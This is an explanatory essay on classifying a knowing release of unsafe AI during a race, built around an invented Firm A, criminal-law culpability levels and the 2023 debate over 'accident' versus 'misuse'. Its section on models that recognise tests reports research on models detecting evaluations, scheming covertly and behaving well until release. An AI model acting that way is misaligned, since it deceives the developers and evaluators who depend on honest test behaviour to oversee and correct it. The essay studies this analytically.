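# Whether Knowingly Releasing Unsafe AI in a Race Is Misalignment or Human Failure

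## The question and the argument that depends on it

Companies and governments that develop artificial intelligence sometimes find a problem in testing that would take longer to fix than the schedule allows. If a rival is close behind, waiting could mean losing the lead, and a developer may release a system that it knows to be unsafe. Researchers who study catastrophic risk from AI disagree about how to classify the disaster that might follow. Some definitions count it as misalignment, meaning roughly that an AI system pursued something its developer did not want, while others count it as a human failure, because people knew of the danger and went ahead anyway. The label matters to anyone deciding where to put money and effort, because misalignment is, at first sight, a problem for engineers, while reckless release looks more like a problem for law, regulation and agreements between competitors.

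### Firm A

An invented company, Firm A, has built an agent, an AI system that carries out long tasks with little supervision. The firm's testers estimate a 1% chance that the agent will cause irreparable damage by pursuing a goal that nobody at the firm wants. Releasing the agent now would earn Firm A $10 billion. A disaster would cost the firm $100 billion and everyone else $5 trillion. Six more months of work would remove nearly all the risk, but a rival will launch a competing agent in two months.

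Release gives the firm a 1% chance of losing $100 billion, so its expected loss (the size of the loss multiplied by its probability) is $1 billion. It would earn $10 billion, so it gains $9 billion on average. Everyone else faces a 1% chance of losing $5,000 billion, an expected loss of $50 billion. Release therefore leaves the world as a whole $41 billion worse off on average. Economists call the loss to everyone else an externality, meaning a cost that falls on people who had no part in the decision.

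The 1% is the least certain number here, because no test can measure the chance of an unprecedented disaster very precisely, so it helps to see what happens with other values.

| Chance of disaster | Expected result for Firm A | Expected result for the world, Firm A included |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | loses $10 billion | loses $1,010 billion |
| 10% | breaks even | loses $500 billion |
| 1% | gains $9 billion | loses $41 billion |
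| 0.2% | gains $9.8 billion | loses $0.2 billion |
| 0.1% | gains $9.9 billion | gains $4.9 billion |

So the firm would still profit from release if the true risk were nearly ten times the testers' estimate, but the world would gain only if the risk were less than about a fifth of that estimate. Between roughly 0.2% and 10%, the firm profits from a release that harms society overall. *Safeguarding the Safeguards* (2023) calls this range the "dangerous valley", where the system is safe enough that its developer has reason to release it but not yet safe enough for society to benefit.

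Because of the valley, making the agent safer can leave the world worse off. Suppose the agent had started with a 20% chance of disaster. Firm A would have kept it in the laboratory out of self-interest, and nobody would have been harmed. If its engineers then cut the risk to 1%, the firm would gain by releasing the agent and would do so, and the world's expected result would drop from zero to a loss of $41 billion. The engineers would have to cut the risk to about 0.2% before their work left the world better off than it was with the agent unreleased.

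These figures compare releasing the agent with never releasing it. Firm A could also wait the six months, and without a rival it might well do so. Waiting would save the firm nearly all of its $1 billion expected loss, so it would come out ahead if the delay cost less than that. But if Firm A waits when it has a rival, the rival has the market to itself for four months. Immediate release becomes the better choice if waiting would lose Firm A only a little over a tenth of its $10 billion.

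These calculations are crude. They leave out any risk from the rival's own agent and any value customers would get from the product beyond the price they pay. That value would have to exceed $41 billion for release to be a net benefit to the world.

### What the terms mean

Firm A's agent has a defect, which is the technical property that makes it unsafe. The release decision is the decision to move the agent from testing into real use, which many authors call deployment. The release is knowing because the people deciding are aware of the defect, or at least of a substantial chance of one. The firm is in a race because being first or ahead is worth enough to tempt the competitors to spend less on safety.

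The definition of misalignment that matters most here comes from Paul Christiano, who once ran OpenAI's language model alignment team. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Christiano calls an AI system A aligned with its operator H when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do." He later called this property intent alignment, and misalignment is its absence.

The definition concerns the system's motives, not its knowledge or ability. Christiano's example is an assistant who believes that H likes apples and buys some, when H prefers oranges. The assistant is mistaken but still aligned, because the aim was to get H what H wanted. By the same reasoning, if the 1% risk at Firm A came from errors by an agent that was trying to help, Christiano would call the agent aligned but unreliable. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind draw a similar line in *An Approach to Technical AGI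 Safety and Security*. They reserve "misalignment" for harm that a system knowingly causes against its developer's intent, on a very broad reading of "knowingly", and call the rest "mistakes". Firm A's agent pursues an end that nobody at the firm wants, so it is misaligned under both definitions.

Two features of the definition cause trouble later. First, it is relative to an operator, so an agent that did exactly what Firm A wanted would be aligned with Firm A no matter how badly everyone else fared. Second, it is vague, as Christiano admits. It is unclear what "trying" means for software, and Christiano thinks "what H wants" is even more problematic. It is hard to say what a company wants when it would hate a disaster but has chosen to accept a 1% chance of one.

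Misuse is harm that a person deliberately causes with an AI system, such as when a hacker uses one to attack a power grid. Human failure is harm traced to a person's or organisation's choice rather than to the system's behaviour alone. It doesn't require ill will, so it includes carelessness and reckless gambles.

A risk is structural when the harm arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, and changing one actor or one system would not have prevented it. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) uses the railways of 1914 as an example. The trains ran as their builders intended, but their interlocking timetables pushed governments towards fast, all-or-nothing mobilisation. On one disputed reading, this helped to bring on the First World War.

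The alignment tax is the extra cost, delay or lost performance of making a system aligned, compared with an unaligned alternative. For Firm A, it is six months' work plus any business the rival takes in the meantime. For a safer outcome, either the firm must accept this tax or someone must reduce it.

### The argument from unwanted outcomes

AI companies and academic safety researchers alike treat alignment as a leading route to safe AI, as Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) note in *Misalignment or misuse?*. One argument for putting it first starts from what people want:

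1. Almost nobody wants a global catastrophe.
2. So if AI causes one, the AI will in most cases have served nobody's intentions.
3. An AI system that serves nobody's intentions is misaligned.
4. So research should first make AI systems do what their operators intend.

This argument has considerable merit. In a 2021 interview on Daniel Filan's AI safety podcast, AXRP, Christiano pointed out that a robot army would not kill everyone by acting at random. An outcome that specific takes a long series of well-chosen actions, and something has to direct them. If hardly any humans are trying to cause a catastrophe, it is natural to suspect that the AI system is directing the actions, and a system that does so against its operators' wishes is misaligned by definition.

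In the same interview, Christiano attributed about half of the total risk in the early period when AI takes over intellectual work from people to misalignment. The other half was a mixture in which he found it very hard to say whether a disaster would be a technical or a social failure. This is one researcher's rough guess from 2021, but he works almost entirely on intent alignment, and half is less than the "most cases" in the second step of the argument.

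The word "almost" in the first step also matters, because a handful of people do want a catastrophe, or something close to one, and aligned AI would serve them better than misaligned AI. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung agree that misaligned AI could be catastrophic, but they also hold that AI which faithfully does what its operators want creates a substantial risk of catastrophic misuse, and that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise that risk.

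Firm A poses a different problem for the argument, because nobody in the case is malicious. The first step holds, since everyone at the firm would be horrified by a disaster. The second step is harder to defend. When the disaster comes, the agent's behaviour serves nobody's intentions, but the release served the firm's intention to earn $10 billion before its rival could. The people who decided on the release knew of the 1% risk and accepted it, although they did not want a disaster. The argument moves from what people want to what they will bring about, and ignores that people may accept the risk of an outcome they do not want.

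The last step also has a gap. Making AI do what its operators intend seems like the right priority if developers release misaligned systems because nobody knows how to build aligned ones. But Firm A more or less knows how, and its problem is that it needs six months and thinks it has only two.

Christiano, who wrote the definition on which the argument rests, described much the same predicament to Filan. His is one of the clearer accounts of a risk that people take knowingly. He imagined an algorithm whose outputs are especially likely both to be valuable and to lead to catastrophe, in each case for reasons its owner does not understand. The owner can use the outputs or leave the money to competitors. A company that used them would be a better company with some chance of causing doom each year, and Christiano expected the people willing to make that trade to end up steering the course of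 humanity.

Even small gambles of this kind can matter. If the risk is 1%, Firm A will very probably avoid a disaster, and its managers can sincerely say they expect none. But if ten developers each took the same gamble, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be nearly 10%. With a hundred such releases, it would be about 63%. Independence is a strong assumption, since developers copy one another's methods and may well share defects. Still, a series of decisions that each seem tolerable to the person making them can make a catastrophe likely, even if nobody ever wanted one.

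### Three answers

Suppose that Firm A releases the agent and the 1% outcome occurs. One answer is that this was misalignment, because the agent pursued something its developer did not want. If it had been aligned, the same release would have done no harm. Katja Grace's *Misalignment and misuse* (2020) distinguishes the usual labels by who wanted the bad outcome. In misuse the people involved wanted it, and in misalignment the AI wanted it and its human creators did not. By this test, Firm A's disaster is misalignment. The remaining label, accident, is for outcomes that those in power did not want and that happened through error, though people dispute whether a foreseen harm can be an accident.

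Another answer is that it was a human failure, because the defect could hurt nobody while the agent stayed in the laboratory, and people who knew about the defect decided to release it. *Overview of transformative AI misuse risks* counts "reckless deployment without adequate safeguards" as a form of misuse, alongside deliberately harmful uses such as AI-enabled weapons. Recklessness here means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustified risk. This category fits Firm A imperfectly, because the overview is mainly about what people might do with technically aligned AI, and Firm A's agent is not technically aligned.

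*An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) also attributes the release of unsafe AI to human causes, but more to competition than to character. It lists the "AI race" as one of four sources of catastrophe, separate from malicious use, and describes it as competitive environments compelling actors to deploy unsafe AI.

The remaining answer is that it was both, which Grace concludes after finding the usual labels unhelpful. In Grace's example, a businessman named Bob can buy an AI system that plans business strategy and will make his company thrive. He suspects that if everyone does the same, such systems will control everything within several hundred years. He buys it anyway, much as businesses run petrol vehicles while believing that climate change will be a disaster. The systems eventually turn all the resources in the universe over to a host of thriving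 21st-century businesses. The strange values that win out are the AI's, which sounds like misalignment, but this happened only because people like Bob knowingly chose it, which sounds like misuse. Grace thinks the outcome required both Bob's misuse and the AI's misalignment, and that it makes little sense to trace it to one party's values alone.

Bob expects the bad outcome and doesn't much mind it, because it is centuries away, whereas Firm A minds very much but thinks the outcome will probably be good. Still, each disaster requires both a misaligned system and a person who knowingly uses it. Shah and colleagues allow for such mixtures, writing that their risk areas are neither mutually exclusive nor exhaustive. When a case falls into several areas, they expect it to be productive to combine the safeguards from each.

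## Establishing what the developer knew

Calling Firm A's release reckless assumes that its managers knew about the danger. That is easy to establish in an invented case, because the testers wrote down 1% and the managers read it. After a real disaster, investigators would more likely find a few worrying test results, an engineer who had objected, and executives who remember hearing that everything was fine. The firm may have knowingly taken the risk, nobody may have looked hard enough, or the system may have behaved well only during testing. People loosely describe all of these cases as "known to be unsafe".

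### Four states of mind

Criminal law has long graded states of mind, and its categories work fairly well here. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for US states to adapt, defines four levels of culpability, and each fits a different version of the Firm A case.

| Level | The person's attitude to the harm | Firm A version |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the harm is the conscious object | The managers release the agent because they want it to cause the damage |
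| Knowledge | Aware that the harm is practically certain | The testers report that disaster is almost certain, and the managers release the agent anyway for the revenue |
| Recklessness | Consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk | The managers read the 1% estimate and release the agent |
| Negligence | Unaware of such a risk, but should be aware of it | Nobody ran the tests that competent developers run, so nobody learned of the 1% |

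If the managers wanted the damage, the case is misuse. A firm that ran every test a competent developer would run and still missed the fault falls below the bottom row and is innocent.

The reckless firm and the negligent firm run the same risk, but only the reckless one is aware of it. In both cases the Code also requires a gross deviation from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) gives the example of a driver with bad brakes, who is reckless if they know about the brakes and negligent if they have never checked them.

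The Code sets different standards for knowing about the defect and knowing about the disaster. The defect is a circumstance, a fact about the agent that already exists. A person knows of it if they are aware of a high probability that it exists, unless they actually believe that it does not. The disaster is a result, and a person knows of a result only if they are aware that it is practically certain. So Firm A's managers can know of the defect but be only reckless about the disaster. This would probably be true of most knowing releases.

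The testers' 1% estimate is ambiguous on this point. They may have found the unwanted goal and think it has a 1% chance of leading to disaster. Or they may think there is a 1% chance that the agent has such a goal, in which case disaster would surely follow. The expected loss is the same, but in the first case the managers know of a defect, and in the second they know only of a small chance of one.

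The Code gives no number for a "substantial and unjustifiable" risk, so it doesn't settle whether 1% qualifies. Some scholars, according to *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), call conduct negligent when P × L > B, where P is the probability of harm, L is its size and B is the expected benefit of the conduct. The formula is contested, but the same comparison helps to decide whether a known risk was worth taking. For Firm A, P × L is 1% of $5.1 trillion, or $51 billion, against a benefit to the firm of $10 billion. Developers might reply that AI agents will benefit society so much that even large risks are small by comparison. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* warns against accepting this from people who claim they can predict the benefits accurately but say the harms are impossible to predict. That seems right, though it doesn't settle how large the benefits are. Clatterbuck and colleagues decline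 to give a general threshold for recklessness, because the threshold depends on the stakes and the setting.

The knowledge level is hard to reach for a catastrophe. Firm A starts losing money once the risk passes 10%, so it is unlikely to release an agent that is almost certain to cause a disaster. Knowledge is much easier to reach for small harms that many people face. Suppose a million customers use the agent and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing important files. The firm can't predict which customers will lose files, but it should expect about 100 losses and can be practically certain some will occur.

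### Carlsmith's model of a release decision

Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021) contains a useful model of how people come to release a dangerous system. Carlsmith, a philosopher, supposes that a system will in fact seek power in ways nobody intended once it is in use, and asks why anyone would release it. His answer depends on what the decision-makers believe about the system's alignment and which benefits and drawbacks they consider, both if the system turns out to be aligned and if it does not.

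Developers' beliefs about a system's safety depend on how hard they have looked for problems, how good their tools are and how closely their tests resemble real use. Experience with earlier failures and good judgement also help. The system may also mislead them, because a capable system with aims of its own would have reason to behave well until its release.

Carlsmith lists profit, power, prestige, scientific excitement and the chance to solve social problems as benefits of release, along with keeping up with a competitor or stopping someone else from releasing first. Some of these benefits may come even if the system is misaligned. A firm can make money before anything goes wrong, or expect to contain the trouble when it comes. Decision-makers may weigh the benefits against lost sales, legal and reputational damage, harm to themselves and their families, and harm to everyone else. As an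 example of how large the losses can be, Carlsmith cites an estimate of about $20 billion in direct costs to Boeing from the 737 MAX crashes.

In this model, a release can go wrong because the decision-makers have wrong beliefs or because they leave out costs that fall on others. Only the second error produces a knowing release like Firm A's.

Carlsmith claims that developers will rarely ship a blatantly failing system. An agent that ignores instructions or misunderstands obvious requests isn't much use, and even careless developers would test a product enough to notice. The dangerous systems are useful ones that pass their tests. Carlsmith compares them to genetically engineered chimpanzees, cleverer than people, that design vaccines and win elections for their users in return for food and entertainment. People would find it very hard not to use them, even if they suspected that the chimpanzees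 would seize power given the chance.

The second claim is that some actors may "knowingly accept non-trivial (though probably not overwhelming) risk" of their own death or permanent disempowerment. Carlsmith expects this when competition is especially bad, during military conflict, or when success would bring very large gains. People have often risked their lives for glory, ideology or scientific discovery, so they might also order a release knowing that it could kill them.

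These claims are compatible, because a developer can knowingly release an unsafe system that is not visibly broken. More often, the system would work well nearly all the time, and the people releasing it would know that there is some chance it will go badly wrong. They can point to thousands of successful runs, and the evidence against them may be one paragraph in a test report.

Carlsmith does not estimate what share of dangerous releases would be knowing. But the model suggests that people who have underestimated the risk would make more dangerous releases than people who have judged it correctly, because optimists are more willing to release. Suppose ten developers with Firm A's payoffs each have an agent whose true risk is 12%, and their estimates range from 4% to 20%. They will release only if their estimate is below 10%, so everyone who releases will have underestimated the risk. Trout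 (2024) similarly argues in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that the most commercially successful developers are likely to be those who most underestimate the risks.

Being mistaken does not make these developers innocent. Even the most optimistic developer in this example accepts what it believes to be a 4% risk, about twenty times the level at which release stops being worthwhile for the world. Under the Code, a mistake excuses someone only if it removes the state of mind in question, and a developer who believes the risk is 4% is still aware of a very serious risk. A developer who honestly put the risk at 0.05%, which would be worth taking, would be negligent if the estimate was badly careless and innocent otherwise. Many real cases would probably fall between a clear-eyed gamble and an honest mistake, with people who knew there was some danger but told themselves it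 was smaller than it was.

How much developers know could change over time. If weaker systems are caught misbehaving, it becomes less plausible that developers are unaware of the danger. Carlsmith thinks nearly all reasonably cautious developers may eventually know that some highly capable agents are prone to seek power, and that this may not be enough to stop the agents' use. But more capable systems would also be better at avoiding detection, which would leave more developers deceived.

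### Evidence of knowledge

The best evidence is whatever people at the firm wrote down before the release. *Operational Agency* (2026) notes that product liability law already lets claimants use a company's internal safety reports and risk analyses to prove knowledge or foreseeability. A test report proves that somebody at the firm had the result. Showing that the managers had it too requires further evidence, such as the minutes of the meeting where they approved the release.

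A system card is a dated public document in which a developer describes a model's tests and known problems. A developer that describes a fault there can hardly claim later that it didn't know about it. A fault's absence from the card is only weak evidence that the developer didn't know, because the developer chooses what to publish. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. It can reveal more than a list of scores, because its authors have to state their assumptions. If a disaster results from an assumption that reviewers had marked as doubtful, the managers will struggle to claim that nobody had thought of it.

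Internal objections are harder to weigh, because in a large company somebody objects to almost every release. Clatterbuck and colleagues recount that before an Uber self-driving car killed a pedestrian in 2018, people working on the system had reportedly warned that it was not ready for the road. An objection is stronger evidence of what the developer knew if it named the fault that later caused the harm and reached someone with the power to delay the release, and weaker if managers investigated it and had good grounds for rejecting it.

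Many AI companies have also said publicly that their technology could be catastrophic. These statements show awareness of a general danger, not of a defect in a particular system. They are more relevant to negligence. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that when companies acknowledge catastrophic risks and commit to safety standards, they strengthen the case that reasonable care requires meeting those standards.

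### Hindsight

Investigators look at this evidence after the disaster, when they know which warning was correct. *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias* reports an experiment in which people who judged with hindsight gave the actual outcome an average probability of about 59%. When the experimenters then told them to judge as if they did not know the outcome, the average fell to about 49%. The bias is considerable, but explicitly asking people to set the outcome aside can reduce it.

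*Older and younger adults' hindsight bias after positive and negative outcomes* separates three effects: misremembering one's earlier judgement, feeling that the outcome was bound to happen, and feeling that one knew it all along. Misremembering makes witnesses unreliable about their past estimates, which is a good reason to prefer dated documents to interviews. The feeling of having known it all along can make an innocent developer look negligent, because the investigator finds the fault obvious and concludes that anyone would have seen it.

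Not all of this reasoning is a bias, because a disaster is evidence that the risk was high. Suppose an investigator thought beforehand that Firm A's true risk was equally likely to be 1% or 20%. After a disaster, the investigator should put the chance that it was 20% at about 95%, since a disaster is twenty times as likely if the risk was 20%. But this conclusion about the agent is not evidence of what the managers believed, and they may have had excellent reasons for thinking the risk was 1%.

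### Scattered knowledge and avoided tests

A firm's employees can together know enough to recognize a danger without any one of them knowing all the relevant facts. Suppose one of Firm A's testers knows that the agent goes wrong on tasks lasting more than a day, and a salesperson knows that customers plan to run it for weeks. Neither sees the danger, and the chief executive has heard neither fact. Did Firm A know that the agent was unsafe to release?

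US courts have answered this in two ways. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), the First Circuit federal appeals court upheld the conviction of a bank that had failed to report 31 large cash withdrawals. The court approved a jury instruction that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, another knew a second part and another a third, the bank knew them all. The bank objected that it would then be convicted merely for poor internal communication. But there was plenty of other evidence against it, including a memo to head tellers and branch managers, and testimony that one head teller had deliberately not reported the customer because he was "a good customer".

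Nyquist, Bronstein and Woldemichael (2026), in *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics*, argue that the court's finding of intent rested on that teller, not on collective knowledge. They report that courts have generally refused to infer guilty intent by combining innocent pieces of information, and that US Justice Department officials said in 2025 that they did not want to hold companies liable for knowledge scattered among employees. All three are lawyers at a firm that defends companies, and they welcome the change, but their distinction between intent and collective knowledge is sensible. Adding up what employees know can show that a firm had the information, but not that anyone decided to ignore the danger. Unless someone kept the facts apart on purpose, Firm A's failure in this example looks like negligence in handling information.

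Requiring one fully informed person rewards firms for not having one. In *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, the legal scholar Mihailis Diamantis points out that a company is easier to prosecute when individual employees know more, which gives it a reason to limit what they know. Nyquist and colleagues warn companies that prosecutors may treat deliberately compartmentalizing information as intentional conduct.

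Firm A could also avoid knowledge by not running a test. Lawyers call this wilful blindness, and the US Supreme Court set two requirements for it in *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011, reproduced by FindLaw): the defendant must believe there is a high probability that a fact exists, and take deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. The Court thought indifference to a known risk was not enough, as the National Law Review's *Turning Blind Eye to Critical Facts Leads to Induced Infringement* explains.

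If Firm A's managers strongly suspect a hidden goal and cancel the test that would reveal it, they count as knowing of the defect. If they cancel the test because they are short of time and expect it to find nothing, they are not wilfully blind, though they may be reckless or negligent. A race makes these cases hard to tell apart because it always gives managers a respectable reason to skip a test. The time and money the test would have taken are a useful clue. Perrier (2025) argues in *Operationalising Extended Cognition* that a firm's decision not to investigate is better evidence of wilful blindness when it could have settled the question cheaply and quickly. A developer can plausibly blame a deadline for skipping a six-month study, but not for skipping a test that takes an afternoon.

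### Models that recognise tests

Even a developer that tests thoroughly may learn less than it thinks, because AI models can often tell a test from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) measured how well models could distinguish transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use. Leading models performed well above chance, and four open-source models scored between 0.78 and 0.81, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

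Models also seem to recognise tests while taking them. *The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) collects the published evidence. Anthropic examined its models' internal representations and found signs of test recognition in about 26% of problems from a standard coding benchmark and 16% of those from a destructive coding test, but in under 1% of real conversations. OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, showed that recognition could affect behaviour. A model's covert misbehaviour increased when the researchers suppressed its reasoning about its situation and decreased when they introduced reasoning about being tested.

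Vishwarupe and colleagues define the evaluation differential as a behaviour's rate in test-like conditions minus its rate in realistic ones. In their worked example, a model schemes (covertly pursues aims of its own) in 5% of tests, and its developer says the rate in use will be below 10%. If other evidence suggests that testing suppresses scheming by 20 percentage points, the differential is −20 points and the real rate is 25%. To discover this, the developer has to compare the model's behaviour in test-like and realistic conditions, because running more of the same tests would not reveal it.

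A gap like this could lead Firm A to make a harmful release in good faith. If the testers had measured a risk of 0.1%, release would have looked worthwhile for the world, with an expected gain of $4.9 billion. But if the agent had recognised that it was being tested and the true risk was 1%, the same release would have carried an expected loss of $41 billion.

It is still unclear how often models behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites work by Abdelnabi and Salem in which the effect varied in size and direction between models. It also cites a 2026 study by Knecht and colleagues, who added or removed statements about being tested in the reasoning of open-weight models and found at most small effects on their answers. This is somewhat reassuring, but a model may recognise a test without stating it, so recognition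 could still have larger effects than the statements did.

A developer that sees its model recognising tests therefore knows that good scores are weaker evidence than they look, though it does not know that the model is defective. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case in which an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. A developer that released a powerful agent after such a refusal, without investigating further, could not claim that its tests had shown the agent to be safe. It could try adjusting the model's internal activity. The same paper describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues did this to a model trained to behave differently under test, and the model then behaved as it did with real users. Now that this research is public, a developer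 that relies on good test scores alone has a much weaker excuse than it would have had a few years ago.

### A checklist

These questions sort a case by what the decision-makers thought about the harm. Firm A's case stops at the fourth question, so its knowing release was reckless.

1. Who made the decision, and when? Use only the information they had on that date.
2. Did they want the harm? If so, the case is misuse.
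3. Were they practically certain that the release would cause it? If so, they caused it **knowingly**.
4. Were they aware of a substantial risk that the likely benefits did not justify? If so, they were **reckless**. Treat them as aware of a defect if they thought it highly probable and deliberately avoided confirming it.
5. If they were unaware of such a risk, would a competent developer have found it by running the usual tests, sharing results between teams and checking whether the system recognised its tests? If so, they were **negligent**.
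6. If none of these applies, they were **innocent**, even if the system was badly misaligned.

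## Deciding whether a foreseen harm was wanted

Whether the decision-makers wanted the harm is harder to answer than it looks. Firm A's managers did not want a disaster and would be horrified by one, but they read the 1% estimate, weighed the risk against $10 billion, and released the agent anyway. Saying that "nobody wanted it" leaves out that decision. In early 2023, AI safety researchers argued at length about how to describe such cases. They disagreed partly about words and partly about how a catastrophe would happen, and it took them a while to tell the two kinds of disagreement apart.

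### Krueger's objection

The argument began with David Krueger's *Why I hate the "accident vs. misuse" AI x-risk dichotomy* (2023). Krueger, a machine learning researcher, objected to sorting existential risks ("x-risks"), meaning risks of human extinction or a similarly permanent disaster, into accidents and misuse because he thought both words were misleading.

Krueger thinks "accident" makes a disaster sound unpredictable when it was an obvious risk that people did not take seriously enough. The developers should have known better, some almost certainly did, and good intentions are no excuse. "Misuse" suggests that someone destroyed the world on purpose. Almost nobody wants to do that, but Krueger thinks most people are somewhat selfish and would accept some risk to everyone in return for a large personal benefit. This describes Firm A very well.

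Krueger also claimed that the large majority of existential risk from AI is structural, like climate change. He expects developers to release systems recklessly and negligently, ignoring the harm to others, because he thinks this happens by default with any technology that can greatly harm outsiders, unless regulation prevents it. This use of "structural" is looser than usual. In the strict sense, the harm was not structural if stopping Firm A would have prevented the disaster, however strong the incentives were.

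### The replies

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most of what people can do), thinks it is well worth distinguishing between cases where an AGI kills everyone and the people who turned it on wanted that to happen, and cases where they didn't. Safety researchers nearly always worry about the unwanted case, but Byrnes finds that newcomers assume the wanted one, and keep assuming it after he has corrected them 25 times. He needs a word for the unwanted case, and "accident" is the obvious candidate.

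Byrnes also couldn't see how the word "accident" excused anyone. If a driver shuts his eyes for a dare and accidentally crashes through a shop front, people still blame him. President Carter's commission on the "accident" at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant assigned plenty of blame in its report.

Firm A's disaster is an accident by Byrnes's test because the managers did not want it. The same disaster would also be an accident at a firm that never ran the usual tests, or at one that took every reasonable precaution. His distinction helps explain that the AI was out of control, but an investigator would still need the degrees of knowledge to tell these firms apart.

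Rob Bensinger, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies AI risk, considered a mixed case in which someone tries to become dictator with the help of an AI system but fails to align it, and the system causes a catastrophe of its own. Bensinger would count this as an accident, because the would-be dictator's plans for the AI don't matter if he is completely unable to carry them out, and events would unfold much as they would in any other accident.

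That seems to describe the catastrophe correctly, but it is less convincing as a guide to preventing the next one. A person who hopes to rule the world has more to gain than an ordinary firm and might accept a much larger risk. Better alignment methods would not make him safe to others, since they would give him a better chance of succeeding.

One commenter suggested replacing "accident" with "recklessness" or "gross negligence". Bensinger thought this would backfire, because researchers would examine their own minds, find nothing that felt reckless, and conclude that the warning was meant for someone else. He also thought it would shift attention from the AI to arguments about people's psychology. He himself objected to "accident" because it sounds minor, like breaking a plate.

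John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, said that he usually associates the word "accident" with a painfully obvious risk that nobody mitigated, which is how he understands most industrial accidents. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind gave the example of the Boeing 737 MAX crashes, which people call accidents while blaming Boeing for them. Shah thought that "structural" was the word that excuses people, because it suggests that the fault lay in the structure rather than with any particular person or organisation. He agreed that "accident" suggests blamelessness in situations that don't involve releasing a product. Seb Farquhar, also of Google DeepMind, thought that Wentworth and Krueger did not really disagree. He took Krueger to be describing negligent but unintended harm, which falls between accident and misuse and could make up most of the risk.

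Krueger conceded that Shah had a good point, but he worried that people would then think developers just needed to be more careful and overlook the incentives pushing them to be less careful. He answered Byrnes, "A known side-effect is not an accident." He asked Bensinger whether "intend" meant that the developers sought the outcome or only that it was a known or predictable result of what they did.

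### Words and facts

Byrnes was unsure how much of this was a dispute about the word "accident". To find out, he asked whether Krueger would still object if a browser extension replaced "accident" everywhere with "incident that was not specifically intended & desired" by the people who ran the AGI code.

He would, for two reasons. He thought the replacement would cause confusion, because people who write "accident" often go on to argue as if nobody had foreseen the harm. Surveys of readers could more or less settle this point about language. He also thought the phrase implies that there is such a thing as "the AGI code", which leaves out many possible catastrophes. That is a claim about how things might go wrong, and people would still dispute it even if they all agreed on a vocabulary.

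The verbal dispute shrank when Krueger added a note saying that he objected mainly to using "accident" and "misuse" as a dichotomy, and Byrnes agreed that it was a bad one. Byrnes's counterexample was a war in which both sides use AGI and humanity dies in the crossfire. The generals on each side want to win even if it means killing enemies and bystanders, and their systems try to do that. Byrnes would not call this an accident, since the systems did what their designers intended, but he would not necessarily call it misuse either. Krueger replied that it would be odd to say the designers had intended everyone's death. He suggested thinking of intentions as incomplete specifications, in this case a request for victory that did not specify that anyone should be left alive.

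They continued to disagree about the facts. Byrnes regards cases with unclear intentions as edge cases, because an AI that seizes power and kills everyone is clearly doing something its designers did not want. Krueger thinks the line between intended and unintended behaviour is less solid than it looks. He also thinks an agreement never to build AGI would be significantly easier to reach than an agreement to wait until it is safe, whereas Byrnes thinks people might delay AGI but not put it off forever. Krueger also claims that most of the risk is structural, which he supported with an analogy to climate change rather than an estimate.

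These factual disagreements don't affect the Firm A case, because it is invented and its facts are fixed. Byrnes and Krueger could both accept that the managers knew of a 1% risk, did not seek a disaster and deserve blame for it. That leaves the question put to Bensinger, about how seeking an outcome differs from merely foreseeing it.

### Double effect

Philosophers have argued about that difference since at least the thirteenth century. Thomas Aquinas held that a person may kill an attacker in self-defence if the aim is to save their own life and the killing is "beside the intention". The doctrine of double effect, which grew out of this, holds that people may sometimes cause a serious harm as a side effect of pursuing a good end, even though they may not cause the same harm as a means to that end.

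The usual example is a pair of bomber pilots. One bombs civilians to break the enemy's morale. The other bombs a military target and foresees that just as many civilians nearby will die. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the first pilot and may excuse the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* gives two traditional formulations, which come to much the same four conditions:

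1. The act is good in itself, or at least neutral.
2. The person intends the good effect and not the bad one.
3. The bad effect is not the means of producing the good one.
4. The good effect is important enough to justify allowing the bad one.

Firm A meets the first three conditions. Selling a software agent is a neutral act, the managers want the revenue and not the disaster, and the disaster is not how they earn the revenue. But on the original figures the firm fails the fourth, because the expected loss far exceeds the revenue.

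The political philosopher Michael Walzer argues for a further requirement, that people who foresee harming others must accept some extra risk or give up some of the benefit to keep the harm as small as they can. Firm A could have waited for the safety work but decided that it would lose too much business.

"We never wanted this to happen" is a much weaker defence than it sounds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns against reading the doctrine of double effect as permission to cause any harm that one foresees but does not intend. A doctor may give a dying patient morphine for pain despite foreseeing a risk to life, but may not give a lethal dose to a patient with kidney stones, even if the only aim is to relieve the pain.

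The doctrine has many critics. Some think the fourth condition is too vague and that more specific principles actually determine which acts are permissible. Others think a bad intention reveals a flaw in the person's reasoning but cannot make an otherwise permissible act wrong. An investigator who only wants to classify a case can set most of this aside, because calling a harm a side effect does not imply that it was permissible or impermissible.

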